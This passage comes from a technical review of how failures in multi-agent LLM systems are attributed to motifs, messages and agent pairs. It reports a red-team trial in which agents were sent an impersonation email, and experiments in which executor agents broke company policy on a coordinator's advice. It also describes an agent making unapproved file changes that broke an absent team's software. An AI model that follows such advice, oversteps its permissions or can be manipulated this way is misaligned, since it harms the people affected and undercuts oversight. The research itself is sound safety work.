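First-round mistakes still matter greatly. In the non-coding datasets, the first-round majority was wrong in 61 per cent of debates, and the team recovered in only a third of those. The agents lost a correct majority in 4 per cent of all debates, so about 92 per cent of the wrong final answers started with a wrong majority. Most of these failures look jointly caused by the initial mistake and the agents' failure to correct it. A single label based on the earliest-error rule would record only the first mistake, and a developer who read only the 94.9 per cent figure might ignore that mistake.

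The study also measured which errors tend to follow which. After premature consensus, agents ignored a later correction 1.6 times as often as they did at the same stage of other debates. Premature consensus was also 1.2 times as common after agents had ignored a correction. EDGE can't represent this two-way relationship, because an edge requires one error type to come first in at least 55 per cent of traces, which can't be true in both directions.

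These figures describe sequences, and the study doesn't treat them as causal. Its comparisons between team designs come closer to a causal test, because the teams answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. On two datasets that require combining facts from several documents, giving the agents access to evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Premature consensus also became less common, although the agents weren't instructed to agree more slowly, so missing information may cause some of it. Increasing team size from three to seven agents didn't significantly reduce failures, and larger teams overrode a correct minority more often.

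### Writing a pattern as a motif

"Premature consensus" is a judgement about a whole debate, and different readers may apply it differently. When the study had a model label the same debates twice, the two sets of labels agreed 81 per cent of the time. A message motif can be much more precise because a program can search for it. In network analysis, a temporal motif is a small pattern of links that occur in a set order within a limited time. For messages between agents, a definition needs:

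- a sender and a receiver for each message, given as roles, with the same letter always standing for the same agent
- a type for each message, such as a request, a claim or a confirmation
- the order of the messages
- a window, meaning the longest time or number of steps between the first message and the last
- any action that must be absent, such as an independent check

A run contains the motif if messages m₁ to mₖ match these descriptions, their times satisfy t₁ < t₂ < … < tₖ, and tₖ − t₁ is no longer than the window. A motif can also require a minimum number of repeats, which the ten-slip run would need. A developer would then see where the motif occurs and how often it appears in failed and successful runs. The frequency in successful runs is essential because a motif found in 80 per cent of failures is uninteresting if it also occurs in 80 per cent of successes.

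In the ticket run, the two agents confirm 480 to each other in only two messages, one from each, and each message cites the other agent's approval. Neither agent recalculates the number or rereads the user's request.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complicated example from a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to make real agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts and used the chat service Discord. A researcher emailed two of them, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. The researcher wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts and that the agents should ignore messages from those accounts.

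Both agents correctly recognised the email as an attempt at manipulation and refused. But they confirmed Andy's identity by asking the Discord account that the email had called into question. A reply from the account said it was still Andy, and both agents accepted this as proof, although anyone who had stolen the account could have sent the same reply. They also praised each other for spotting the trick, even though both were relying on that account.

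As a motif, the exchange might look like this:

| Order | Sender | Receiver | Message type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsider | X and Y | Warning that account S is compromised |
| 2 | X | S | Request to confirm identity |
| 3 | S | X | Confirmation |
| 4 | X | Y | Claim that the warning is false, relying on S |
| 5 | Y | X | Agreement, also relying on S |

The absent action is a check that doesn't depend on S, such as contacting another person who knows Andy. The length of the window would need to be chosen carefully. These agents checked for new work every 30 minutes by default, so a ten-minute window could split the exchange, while a window of several days would combine unrelated conversations.

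The agents correctly concluded that the email was fake, so the run did not fail, but their method would have misled them if the warning had been true. A search for causes of failure would have missed the motif here, though a developer would want to know about it. The motif becomes dangerous only when S is compromised, so its frequency in ordinary failures may be a poor measure of the risk.

The content of the messages in the table matters as much as their pattern. In another case from the same trial, a researcher asked both agents to move a file. Doug refused and Mira agreed. When they later discussed the request, Doug warned Mira that it resembled social engineering, and Mira decided to refuse such requests in future. This too was a back-and-forth that ended in agreement, but Doug's objection gave Mira a reason to reconsider. A program that counted only who wrote to whom could treat the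 two cases as the same motif.

### A pattern in failures may not be their cause

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) provide a good test of how much a developer can learn from frequencies. They had pairs of GPT-4o agents solve four kinds of puzzle in which each agent could see or do something that the other could not. In one, an agent had to describe a sequence of abstract shapes so that its partner could reproduce it. The pairs had 30 turns and solved 242 of the 400 puzzles. GPT-4o then listed the errors in each conversation, and Hernandez and Wilson grouped these into six patterns. The patterns describe behaviour in general terms and don't meet the definition of a motif above, but the same statistical problems apply.

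The pattern most strongly linked to failure was poor feedback integration, in which agents receive feedback but don't act on it. One agent, for instance, submitted a sequence of shapes, learned that two were wrong, tried a different sequence, and then resubmitted the first. This pattern appeared in 78.5 per cent of failures and 21.5 per cent of successes. Of the conversations with the pattern, 70 per cent failed, compared with 15 per cent of those without it.

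Two features of the experiment exaggerate this large difference. First, a conversation failed only by reaching the 30-turn limit, whereas the average success took 11 turns, so any pattern had more chances to appear in failed conversations. A pattern with a 5 per cent chance of appearing on each turn would occur in 79 per cent of 30-turn conversations and 43 per cent of 11-turn ones. Second, a pair that gets the answer right on its first attempt has no negative feedback to ignore.

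The other is puzzle difficulty. The puzzle with abstract shapes was the hardest, with 66 failures and 34 successes, and 64 per cent of the feedback errors occurred in it. Any habit common in that puzzle will look like a sign of failure when the results from all four puzzles are combined.

Raw frequencies can make verification errors look helpful. These errors, which include declaring a puzzle finished when a tool still reports a difference, appeared in 89.3 per cent of successes but only 70.3 per cent of failures. Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs checked more often and so had more chances to check badly. The errors were also most common in the two easiest puzzles. In a statistical model that accounted for the puzzle and the other five patterns, verification errors were associated with failure, though less strongly than poor use of feedback was.

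That model is an improvement, but it doesn't include conversation length. It also can't show whether agents fail because they ignore feedback or ignore feedback because they are already stuck. For example, agents that can't tell the shapes apart may go back to an old answer because they have no better idea.

Hernandez and Wilson also tried to change the outcome by adding six instructions to the agents' prompts. The success rate rose from 60.5 to 70.5 per cent over 200 new conversations, which is evidence that the advice as a whole helped. But the instructions addressed all six patterns at once, and some were simply good advice for solving puzzles, such as changing one thing at a time. The experiment doesn't show which instruction helped, or whether any worked by making its pattern less common.

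### An experiment that could show causation

To find out whether a motif causes failures, an experimenter has to interrupt it in some runs and leave it alone in others. The abstract-shapes puzzle would be a good place to start because its motif is an agent resubmitting a sequence that the tool has already rejected, and a program can detect exactly when that is about to happen.

At that moment, the program would save the state of the conversation and assign it at random to one of three groups. In one group, the agent may resubmit the sequence. In the second, it first receives a reminder that the sequence was wrong, but may still submit it. In the third, it receives the same reminder and has to choose a sequence it hasn't tried. The comparison between the last two groups isolates the effect of preventing the repeat, since both receive the same information. Detecting a fall in the failure rate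 from 66 to 56 per cent would take about 370 conversations in each group. (This assumes the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, at a 5 per cent significance level.)

An experimenter could also add the motif to conversations that were going well and see whether more of them failed. This would help with overdetermined failures, which interrupting the motif can't prevent.

A simple intervention on a motif made of several messages is to withhold one of them. Suppose the experimenter withholds the checker's approval in the ticket run, and the solver redoes its calculation. The solver will get 480 again because the planner's instruction is still wrong. The run succeeds only if the interruption leads an agent to compare the answer with the user's request. If the run still fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the mutual confirmation was harmless.

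The program must also recognise the motif before it is complete. This is easy for a repeated answer but harder for a motif such as premature consensus. The debate study trained a model to predict premature consensus one round ahead from changes in the agents' answers and confidence. The model predicted 69 per cent of cases, but 40 per cent of its warnings were false. An experiment that relied on it would often interrupt debates that were not heading for premature consensus, which would make a real effect look smaller.

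The benchmarks discussed so far score agents, steps, types of error or degrees of responsibility, but none scores motif attribution. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compares 12 earlier datasets and taxonomies and finds that only MAST treats communication between agents as its main subject, and only partly.

A benchmark for motifs would need runs where the pattern was present but harmless as well as runs where it caused the failure. Otherwise, a method could score well by reporting every mutual confirmation it found. The benchmark would also need a rule for partial matches, since two methods might identify the same exchange but disagree about which message started it. The labels would have to come from experiments like the one above.

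## SwarmSafe-Delta: measuring the effect of a delivered message

An interaction edge is easier to test than a motif because it involves only one message and one receiver, while a motif's several messages are hard to interrupt cleanly. The experimenter saves the run just before the receiver acts, including everything the other agents have done so far. From that point, the same receiver gets the real message, no message, or a neutral message in the same format. If it behaves the same way in all three cases, there is no sign that the message affected it.

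Replaying the sender's step answers a different question. Suppose the planner misreads the discount rule and sends its instruction to both the solver and the checker. The checker does its own calculation and returns its own total if the two disagree. Let p be the misread rule and p′ the correct one, and let Y(x, y) be the final total when the solver receives x and the checker receives y:

- Y(p, p) = 480
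- Y(p′, p′) = 432
- Y(p′, p) = 480
- Y(p, p′) = 432

Correcting the planner's step changes both messages at once, so it only allows a comparison of the first two totals. The last two totals show that the answer depended on the message to the checker, and that correcting only the solver's copy would have had no effect.

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, call the first kind of change a node intervention and the second an edge intervention. A node intervention is the special case in which every outgoing link carries the same new value. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses arithmetic to show what changing links separately can reveal. The formulas x(y + z) and xy + xz are equal for all values of x, y and z, so changing the inputs can't show which one a system is using. With x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4, setting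 x to 0 only where it multiplies y changes the result of xy + xz from 14 to 8, but x(y + z) has no separate link to change.

### Three deliveries to one executor

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) runs this test on agents that can break a company's rules. Each task involves an operation that a policy allows only under some condition, such as prior approval. In the four-agent teams, two specialists and a coordinator work first, and the coordinator sends a recommendation to an executor. Zhu saves the first three agents' work and varies only what the executor receives.

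The executor chooses one of three scripts: check the condition and then proceed, proceed directly, or do nothing. A program runs the chosen script in a benign version of the task, where the condition is met, and in a risky version, where it isn't. It then checks the resulting state against the policy, so no language model has to judge whether there was a violation.

The main experiment used 48 tasks, four models (Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 Next and Nemotron 3 Super) and five repetitions, for a total of 960 matched blocks. Each block includes all three deliveries.

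| Message delivered | Violations, two-agent team (%) | Violations, four-agent team (%) | Benign tasks completed, four-agent team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 31.7 | 21.4 | 96.5 |
| Neutral | 4.7 | 5.0 | 65.9 |
| None | 0.9 | 1.0 | 55.9 |

In the four-agent teams, the real message raised violations by 16.4 percentage points compared with the neutral one (95 per cent confidence interval 13.1 to 19.5) and by 20.3 points compared with no message (18.2 to 22.4). But the executor also completed far fewer benign tasks without the message, so some of the apparent safety came from the executor doing nothing.

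Zhu also gave one agent the whole job with the same budget. It completed 93.2 per cent of the benign tasks and broke the policy in only 0.7 per cent of the risky ones. This is only weak evidence about the edge's effect, because the single agent also had different information and no separate recommendation to follow.

In all these tasks, the executor could act safely without help. Zhu built 12 other tasks in which the executor needed the message to find out how to check the condition. In these, delivery raised safe completion from 14.6 to 88.7 per cent, a gain of 74.2 points (66.7 to 81.2) before rounding, and violations fell from 10 per cent to none. A message with the wrong route led to safe completion in only 1 of 240 runs. Zhu designed these tasks to depend on the message, so the improvement was expected, but it confirms that the method can detect a helpful edge as well as a harmful one.

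### Is the edge at fault, or the advice?

A follow-up with 959 saved states from four-agent teams varied the message in more ways.

| What the executor received | Violations (%) |
|---|---|
| Original message | 22.7 |
| Original message with a different sender label | 22.2 |
| Neutral text with the same number of words | 6.3 |
| Message with the recommendation masked | 4.2 |
| Original message, after the executor had acted | 1.7 |

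The apparent sender of the message made almost no difference on average. The last row is less informative than it looks, because a message that arrives after the only action can't influence it. The remaining factor is the message's content, and Zhu sorted the messages by what the coordinator had recommended.

| Coordinator's advice | Saved states | Violations with the original message | Violations with neutral text |
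|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed directly | 219 | 218 | 21 |
| Check first | 713 | 0 | 39 |

The executors almost always followed the advice. In these tasks, the edge mostly carried the coordinator's bad advice, so a label naming the coordinator's step would have pointed a developer to much the same place. The edge test also shows that the executor used the advice and estimates how much difference it made. It gives a reason not to cut the edge, since check-first advice seems to have prevented 39 violations. Zhu did this sorting after seeing earlier results and didn't assign the advice at random. In a smaller test that deliberately changed the advice, safe advice lowered violations and risky advice raised them.

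The size of an edge's effect also depends on what the receiver would have done anyway. Qwen and Nemotron coordinators each recommended proceeding directly in roughly a third of cases, but the original message raised the violation rate by 31.7 points for Qwen and 20.1 for Nemotron. The published counts imply that Nemotron executors broke the policy about 14 per cent of the time with neutral text, while Qwen executors almost never did. A Nemotron coordinator therefore receives less blame for equally bad advice. This is the overdetermination problem again, because an edge test is still a but-for test.

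The executor could have refused the advice, because the check-first script was always available. Zhu tested two instructions that encourage refusal. Telling the executor to treat recommendations as evidence without authority cut violations by 9.4 points, but it also cut completed benign tasks by 17.7 points. Telling it to check the policy's conditions before acting cut both by 8.9 points. The same messages caused fewer violations under either instruction, so the executor's readiness to follow them was part of the cause.

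### One sender, different receivers

Zhu's coordinator and executor always run on the same model, so the experiment can't show whether another receiver would have handled the message better. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the receiver. A sender drafts an answer, then the receiver sees the relevant evidence, with or without the draft, and gives the final answer.

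On 120 questions that require combining facts from several documents, drafts from GPT-4o-mini raised the accuracy of a GPT-4o-mini receiver by 21.8 points and lowered that of GLM-5 by 7.8. The sender was right 87 per cent of the time. GLM-5 could answer 100 of the questions alone, so it had little to gain from the drafts, which led it to abandon nine correct answers. The GPT-4o-mini receiver could answer only 67 alone, and with the drafts it gained 29 correct answers and lost one.

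The receivers' prior knowledge doesn't fully explain the difference. Another test used only questions that the receiver could answer alone, and every draft was wrong. GPT-4o-mini switched to a wrong answer in 26.6 per cent of cases and Kimi K2.6 in 4.3 per cent. A label that names the sender's step would be identical for both receivers. From edge credit, a developer can also learn that a wrong draft that is fairly harmless to one agent is dangerous to another.

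Some of the receivers' written reasoning shows that the error was avoidable. One question asked whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter was from the US. DeepSeek V3.2 had evidence that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, and it wrote that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang". It then gave the same answer as its teammate "for consistency".

Even here, a developer who knows only that the edge is harmful may miss a better repair. For database queries on which the sender was wrong, removing its draft raised accuracy by 10.9 points, and replacing the receiver as well added another 10.9. On one set of document questions, the gains were 6.7 and 24.1 points.

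Averages can also hide an edge's effect. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model revise its answers to medical questions after reading another agent's reasoning. Estimated accuracy was 70.9 per cent with the message and 70.3 per cent without it. But the message raised the receiver's final accuracy from 7 to 80 per cent when only the sender had been right, and lowered it from 98 to 42 per cent when only the receiver had been right. An edge's average effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the sender is wrong.

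### Harm that travels through a shared file

An agent can harm others without sending them a message. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies two agents, Alice and Bob, who own different files in a shared code repository. Alice sometimes needs a change to one of Bob's files, and a reviewer is supposed to approve it. When the reviewer stops responding, Bob often makes the change without approval. Some of these changes break software that belongs to an absent team. In one case, Bob raised a page-size limit for every service when only Alice's needed it. A separate setting would have solved her problem safely.

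The paper reports that harm persisted at 33 per cent "even without the communication channel". This is misleading because, according to the prompts in the appendix, the experimenters replaced the group channel with direct messages. Alice and Bob could still talk, and every remaining favour followed a direct request.

| | Group channel | Direct messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a favour (%) | 86.0 | 20.0 |
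| Share of favours on trap tasks that caused harm (%) | 44.7 | 33.3 |

In trap tasks, the obvious change breaks the absent team's software. The 33.3 per cent is a share of the favours on those tasks, and the whole condition had only about 40 favours. If favours were as common on trap tasks as on the others, harm fell from about 38 per cent of trap tasks to 7 per cent. Restricting communication seems to have prevented most of the harm.

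The experiment still exposes a gap in edge-level credit. The absent team never sends or receives a message, so no interaction edge leads to it. The damage reaches the team through a file that Bob edits and the team's software later reads. An edge report would list Alice's request to Bob, and withholding that request might well have prevented the favour. But Bob could have met every such request safely, so much of the outcome depended on how he made the change.

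SwarmSafe-Delta also misses the reviewer's failure to reply, because it tests only delivered messages. In a comparison where the reviewer was always available, favours disappeared and the share of requesters' tests that passed rose from 54 to 93 per cent. Testing delivered messages would not have suggested making the reviewer always available.

To cover cases like this, a trace would need to record who wrote and read each shared file, and treat those links like messages. Choudhury and colleagues already test one such link by undoing a favour's edits and checking whether the absent team's software works again. The trace should also record everyone who read each message, including those it wasn't addressed to. With the group channel, about 60 per cent of the favours were responses to requests that Alice had addressed only to the reviewer.

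### What an edge report should contain

Existing methods use edges in other ways. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) builds links between agents and between steps as evidence for tracing an error to its source. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to reporting edges. They block one link at a time, rerun the team and rank the links by how much the result worsens. But they are looking for links that support success, so they set every negative score to zero, which gives a link that causes failures the same task score as one with no effect.

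For failure attribution, a report on one edge could look like this, with Zhu's main result filled in:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender | Coordinator |
| Receiver | Executor |
| Message | The coordinator's recommendation |
| Outcome measured | Policy violation in the risky version of the task |
| Effect size | +16.4 percentage points |
| 95 per cent interval | 13.1 to 19.5 |
| Comparison condition | Neutral message in the same format |

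The entry for a real run would quote the message. It also needs a separate line for the outcome, because the same messages also raised completion of the benign tasks by about 31 points.

The measured effect depends just as much on the comparison condition. It would be 20.3 points if the report compared the message with silence. A neutral message can also change answers. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), a message about an unrelated question changed between 4 and 30 per cent of receivers' answers, depending on the test. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in repeated strategic interaction, plain dummy text made agents less likely to switch their choices from round to round, while the same text formatted as a partner's message made them more likely to switch. Zhu's finding that the sender's label hardly matters may therefore not hold in such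 settings.

Sometimes the right comparison is a corrected message on the same edge, rather than silence or neutral text. In the first ticket run, the solver receives only the planner's instruction. If that instruction is removed or replaced with neutral text, the solver has nothing to calculate and the run still fails, so the edge appears to have no effect even though it carried the error.

Data from Gong and colleagues show how large this difference can be. On 70 questions that the sender got wrong, the receiver scored 8 per cent with the original draft, 11 per cent with no draft, and 50 per cent when the draft's conclusion was corrected. But a corrected draft also gives the receiver the answer, so the higher score is weaker evidence that the original draft caused the errors. Reporting both comparisons would let the developer see whether the message misled the receiver or merely failed to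 help it.

### From an average to one past failure

Zhu's experiment measures average effects in constructed tasks, but a developer investigating a failure wants to know whether a particular message caused it. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) addresses a similar question, whether a drug caused one patient's death. A trial can show how often patients die with and without the drug, but nobody can observe the same patient both ways.

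The averages do set a limit. If RR is the failure rate with the message divided by the rate without it, the probability that the message caused a given failure is at least

1 − 1/RR,

a bound that *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) discusses for legal cases. With Zhu's rates for real and neutral messages, RR = 21.4 / 5.0 = 4.3, so the probability is at least 77 per cent. Compared with no message, it is at least 95 per cent. These figures apply to a violation picked at random from Zhu's four-agent runs. They don't carry over to a failure in a company's own payment system, where the agents, tasks and messages are different.

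A developer who has saved the state can repeatedly deliver either the original message or the comparison message to the same receiver. If the receiver nearly always fails with the original and almost never with the comparison, the original very probably caused that failure. Repeats are needed because the executor's choice varied in 14 of the 192 cases that Zhu reran unchanged.

Replaying only failed runs also makes an edge look more harmful than it is, because it misses violations that masking introduces in runs that had none. Masking the recommendation prevented 209 of the 218 original violations (96 per cent) but led to 31 new ones, for a net reduction of 178.

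## Agent pairs: blaming a link's two ends and measuring joint effects

Testing an edge as Zhu does requires a reliable record of what the receiver got. If the sender and receiver disagree about what it got and nobody else saw the message, an investigator may only be able to conclude that at least one of the two is at fault.

Naming a pair can also mean that both agents contributed to the failure and that the effect of one depends on the other, as with the planner's misreading and the checker's skipped comparison. This claim needs different evidence and leads to different repairs, so anyone who reports a pair should say which meaning they intend.

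### Faults between two neighbours

Network engineers faced faults they couldn't trace to one device long before LLM agents existed. In some wireless networks, devices forward data for each other, and a faulty or hostile device can drop or alter that data. Awerbuch, Holmer and colleagues (2002), in *An On-Demand Secure Routing Protocol Resilient to Byzantine Failures*, point out that tracing such a fault to one device is provably impossible in some cases, such as when most of the devices are hostile. Their protocol instead attributes the fault to the link between two neighbouring devices. It finds that link after about log n faults on a path of length n, or roughly four faults on a path of 16 links.

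Barak, Goldberg and Xiao (2009), in *Protocols and Lower Bounds for Failure Localization in the Internet*, show that one hostile device is enough to cause the problem. Alice sends data to Bob through a chain of relays that includes two neighbours, R1 and R2. In one case, R2 is hostile and ignores everything from R1. In the other, R1 is hostile and drops all traffic to and from R2, which makes R2 look unresponsive. Alice receives the same evidence in both cases, so whichever relay she blames, she will be wrong in one of them. She can conclude only that the fault lies between R1 and R2.

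Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, apply this reasoning to LLM agents run by different operators. Each agent signs its messages and includes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the previous message, so that later changes to the history can be detected. When a receiver rejects a message, an auditor can't tell whether the sender sent something malformed or the receiver is making a false accusation. Laws and colleagues therefore blame both ends of the link, and they prove that this is sound:

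**Proposition.** If a receiver rejects a message because either the signature check or the check of the whole hash chain fails, then at least one of the sender and the receiver is malicious.

**Proof.** Suppose the sender and receiver are both honest. Then the sender signed the message correctly and added it only to a valid history. Delivery is reliable, so the receiver got exactly what the sender sent. The signature and every hash therefore pass the check, and the receiver accepts the message. But the receiver rejected it, so the two can't both be honest.

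The proof depends on reliable delivery. If the network can damage a message in transit, a receiver may reject it even though both agents are honest. Barak and colleagues' definition allows for this, since under it a protocol may also name a link that failed because of congestion. In the proof, "malicious" also covers an agent that signs messages incorrectly because of a software bug.

The proposition covers only disputes about delivery. If the planner misreads the discount rule but signs its instruction correctly, every check still passes. Delivery disputes should also be rare in a team with one operator, where the code that delivers the messages can record both what an agent sent and what the next one received. Agents that belong to different companies may have no such trusted observer. They would also all have to manage keys and follow the same protocol, and Barak and colleagues prove that,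 in their setting, every relay must hold some secret information.

### Separating the two agents

Further disputes can show which of the two agents is at fault. In *ODSBR*, a later version of the wireless protocol, Awerbuch, Curtmola and colleagues note that a hostile device can bring blame only on its own links. Laws and colleagues expect a reputation scheme to use this, since a malicious agent will keep appearing in flagged links while its honest neighbours build up clean records elsewhere.

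Suppose the auditor flags the link between the planner and the checker, and later the one between the solver and the checker. By the proposition, either the checker is malicious or both the planner and the solver are. If the team has at most one malicious agent, it must be the checker. Two flagged links with no agent in common would mean at least two agents are malicious.

This doesn't work if the malicious agent has only one neighbour, or disputes messages with only one. In a fixed chain from planner to solver to checker, the planner has a single link, and the solver could equally have caused every flag on it, so those flags can never identify the planner as the malicious agent.

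A network can often work around a faulty link without knowing which end is at fault. Awerbuch and colleagues penalize a suspect link so that traffic takes another route, then gradually remove the penalty. A team of agents could also send work around a suspect pair. But a developer who wants to repair the faulty agent has to know which one it is, and a format that requires naming a single agent would force a guess.

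### An index for joint effects

Measuring a joint effect means asking how much one agent's error matters when the other agent's error is also present. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) traces the standard measure to the game theorist Guillermo Owen and its interpretation as an interaction index to Murofushi and Soneda. *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) derives a general version for groups of any size from a few axioms. One of these, symmetry, requires that the result not depend on the players' labels.

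Let v(S) again be the chance of failure when the agents in S keep their recorded actions and all the others choose again. For agents i and j in a team of n, the formula given by Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, becomes

I(i, j) = Σ w(S) × [v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)],

w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!

The sum covers every set S of the other agents, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The weights add up to 1, so the index is a weighted average over these sets.

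In the four-step run with two errors, C's actions make no difference, so the index for A and B is just the expression in brackets with S empty. With q = 0.3, the joint run gives

1 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.09 = +0.49,

and the overdetermined run gives

1 − 1 − 1 + 0.51 = −0.49.

In general, the two values are (1 − q)² and −(1 − q)². *An interaction index for multichoice games (2018)* describes the sign in the same terms as the fire equations, with a positive index indicating behaviour like a minimum and a negative index indicating behaviour like a maximum. A developer can therefore correct either agent if the index is +0.49, but has to correct both if it is −0.49.

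Single-agent Shapley values use the same replays but discard this information. A's error in the joint run has two marginal effects, 0.21 and 0.70. Its Shapley value is their average, 0.455, while the index is their difference, 0.49.

Very different runs can therefore have identical Shapley values:

| Run | v(neither) | v(A) and v(B) | v(both) | Shapley value of each | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
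| Joint, q = 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.455 | +0.49 |
| Two errors whose effects add up | 0.09 | 0.545 | 1 | 0.455 | 0 |
| Overdetermined, q = 0.046 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.455 | −0.91 |
| Overdetermined, q = 0.3 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 | 0.245 | −0.49 |

A developer who saw only "0.455 each" couldn't tell whether correcting one agent would be enough. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* points out that removing one agent at a time gives fully redundant agents zero credit. The index, by contrast, is −1 for two agents that can each do the job alone.

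The sign of the index, like the kind of cause, depends on how the developer describes the outcome. In the overdetermined ticket run, if corrected agents always act correctly, the index is −1 when the outcome is described as "a wrong total" and +1 when it is described as "the total 420". The sign also flips if v measures success instead of failure.

### Evidence from 32 combinations of components

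*Det-MASO* (Wu and Yang, 2026) calculates the index exactly for pairs of trained agents by evaluating every subset of the team. But those agents are neural networks that score stocks for investors, and they don't exchange messages. An experiment on language models gives a better idea of what such measurements look like, although it varies the parts of one agent rather than the members of a team.

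In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) switched five components of a single agent on and off in all 32 combinations. The components were planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, each added as a block of text in the agent's prompt. They share one context, send no messages and have no duties of their own, so they are not agents, and the results can't show how often agents interact.

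The main experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents. In the table, a perfect score is 1. The last row applies the bracketed expression to reasoning and reflection when tool use is already present.

| Components | Score, one random seed | Mean score, ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tool use and reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
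| Tool use and reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tool use, reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Joint effect of reasoning and reflection | +0.126 | +0.045 |

With one seed, adding reasoning or reflection alone lowered the score by about 0.07, but adding both lowered it by only 0.013. Tests of one component at a time would have predicted a much larger drop. Over ten seeds, the joint effect was only about a third as large, so much of the single-seed figure was probably noise.

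The joint effect of reasoning and reflection also depended on which other components were present. Calculated from Liu's scores for all 32 combinations, from the single seed, it ranged from −0.05 with no other components to +0.15 with planning and tool use. The Shapley interaction index averages these effects to about +0.02, which hides nearly all the variation. Adding reasoning lowered the score by 0.07 when tool use was the only other component, but raised it by 0.09 when planning and reflection were also present. Liu found many such reversals. They made up most of the 20 largest violations of diminishing returns, but none of the 20 was statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple comparisons.

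A simpler analysis, however, led Liu to conclude that the effects are mainly additive. A statistical model with a fixed effect for each component explained 87 per cent of the variation in held-out scores, while one that also included an effect for every pair explained 75 per cent. The larger model had to estimate 16 numbers from 32 scores, so its weaker performance doesn't rule out real pair effects, but shows that this experiment can't estimate them reliably.

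Interference between components was also weaker in stronger models. The best combination beat all five together by 32 per cent on the 8-billion-parameter model, by 19 per cent on a 70-billion-parameter one, and by less than 1 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5. The study therefore gives good reason to test combinations before assuming that effects add up, but it is weak evidence that pair effects are large in current systems.

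### The cost of testing pairs

Measuring one pair is practical if the developer already suspects those two agents. It takes four settings, and the recorded run can serve as the one where both errors stay. For the joint run with q = 0.3, estimating the index to within 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence takes about 190 replays of each of the other three settings. Finding only its sign takes far fewer replays.

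Testing every pair takes many more runs. A team of ten has 45 pairs, and computing the index exactly requires all 1,024 combinations of fixed and free agents, or over 100,000 runs at 100 replays each. Sampling within a fixed budget, as Shah does for single-agent Shapley values, would take fewer runs but add noise. A developer could instead free at most two agents at a time and hold the others to their recorded actions, which requires 56 combinations. This measures each pair's joint effect in the run that failed, but not the average that defines the index.

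The result also depends on what replaces an agent's recorded action. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment (2026)*, which concerns reinforcement learning, distinguishes random actions, the actions of a fixed reference policy, and new choices by the same policy. Each of these baselines answers a different question. For the joint run, the choice can change the index from 1 to 0:

| What replaces A's and B's recorded actions | Index |
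|---|---|
| Correct actions | +1 |
| New choices by the same agents, q = 0.3 | +0.49 |
| Choices by weaker agents that err 90 per cent of the time | +0.01 |
| Nothing, so the team can't finish the task | 0 |

Removing an agent entirely may also require changes to the rest of the system. Wu and Yang, for example, have to reweight the remaining agents. The measured effect then includes the effect of that adjustment.

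Even with a clear baseline and unlimited replays, pair scores can miss effects that involve three or more agents. Suppose three solvers vote, all three are wrong, and two wrong votes are enough for failure. If a corrected solver always votes correctly, the joint effect of any two errors is +1 when the third solver is right, because the failure needs both errors, and −1 when the third is wrong, because either error is enough. These effects average to zero for every pair. Marichal and Mathonet give this three-person majority as an example for the Banzhaf index, a closely related index with the same weights in a team of three. The same cancellation gives all 45 pairs in the ten-slip run an index of zero, although no slip could have caused the failure alone.

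Conversely, if a failure needs errors by all three agents, the formula gives each pair +0.5, although no two of the errors could have caused it without the third. A developer who saw only the pair scores might conclude that the team had three separate two-agent problems. An index for groups of three would distinguish one three-agent problem from three two-agent problems, but a team of ten has 120 such groups to test.
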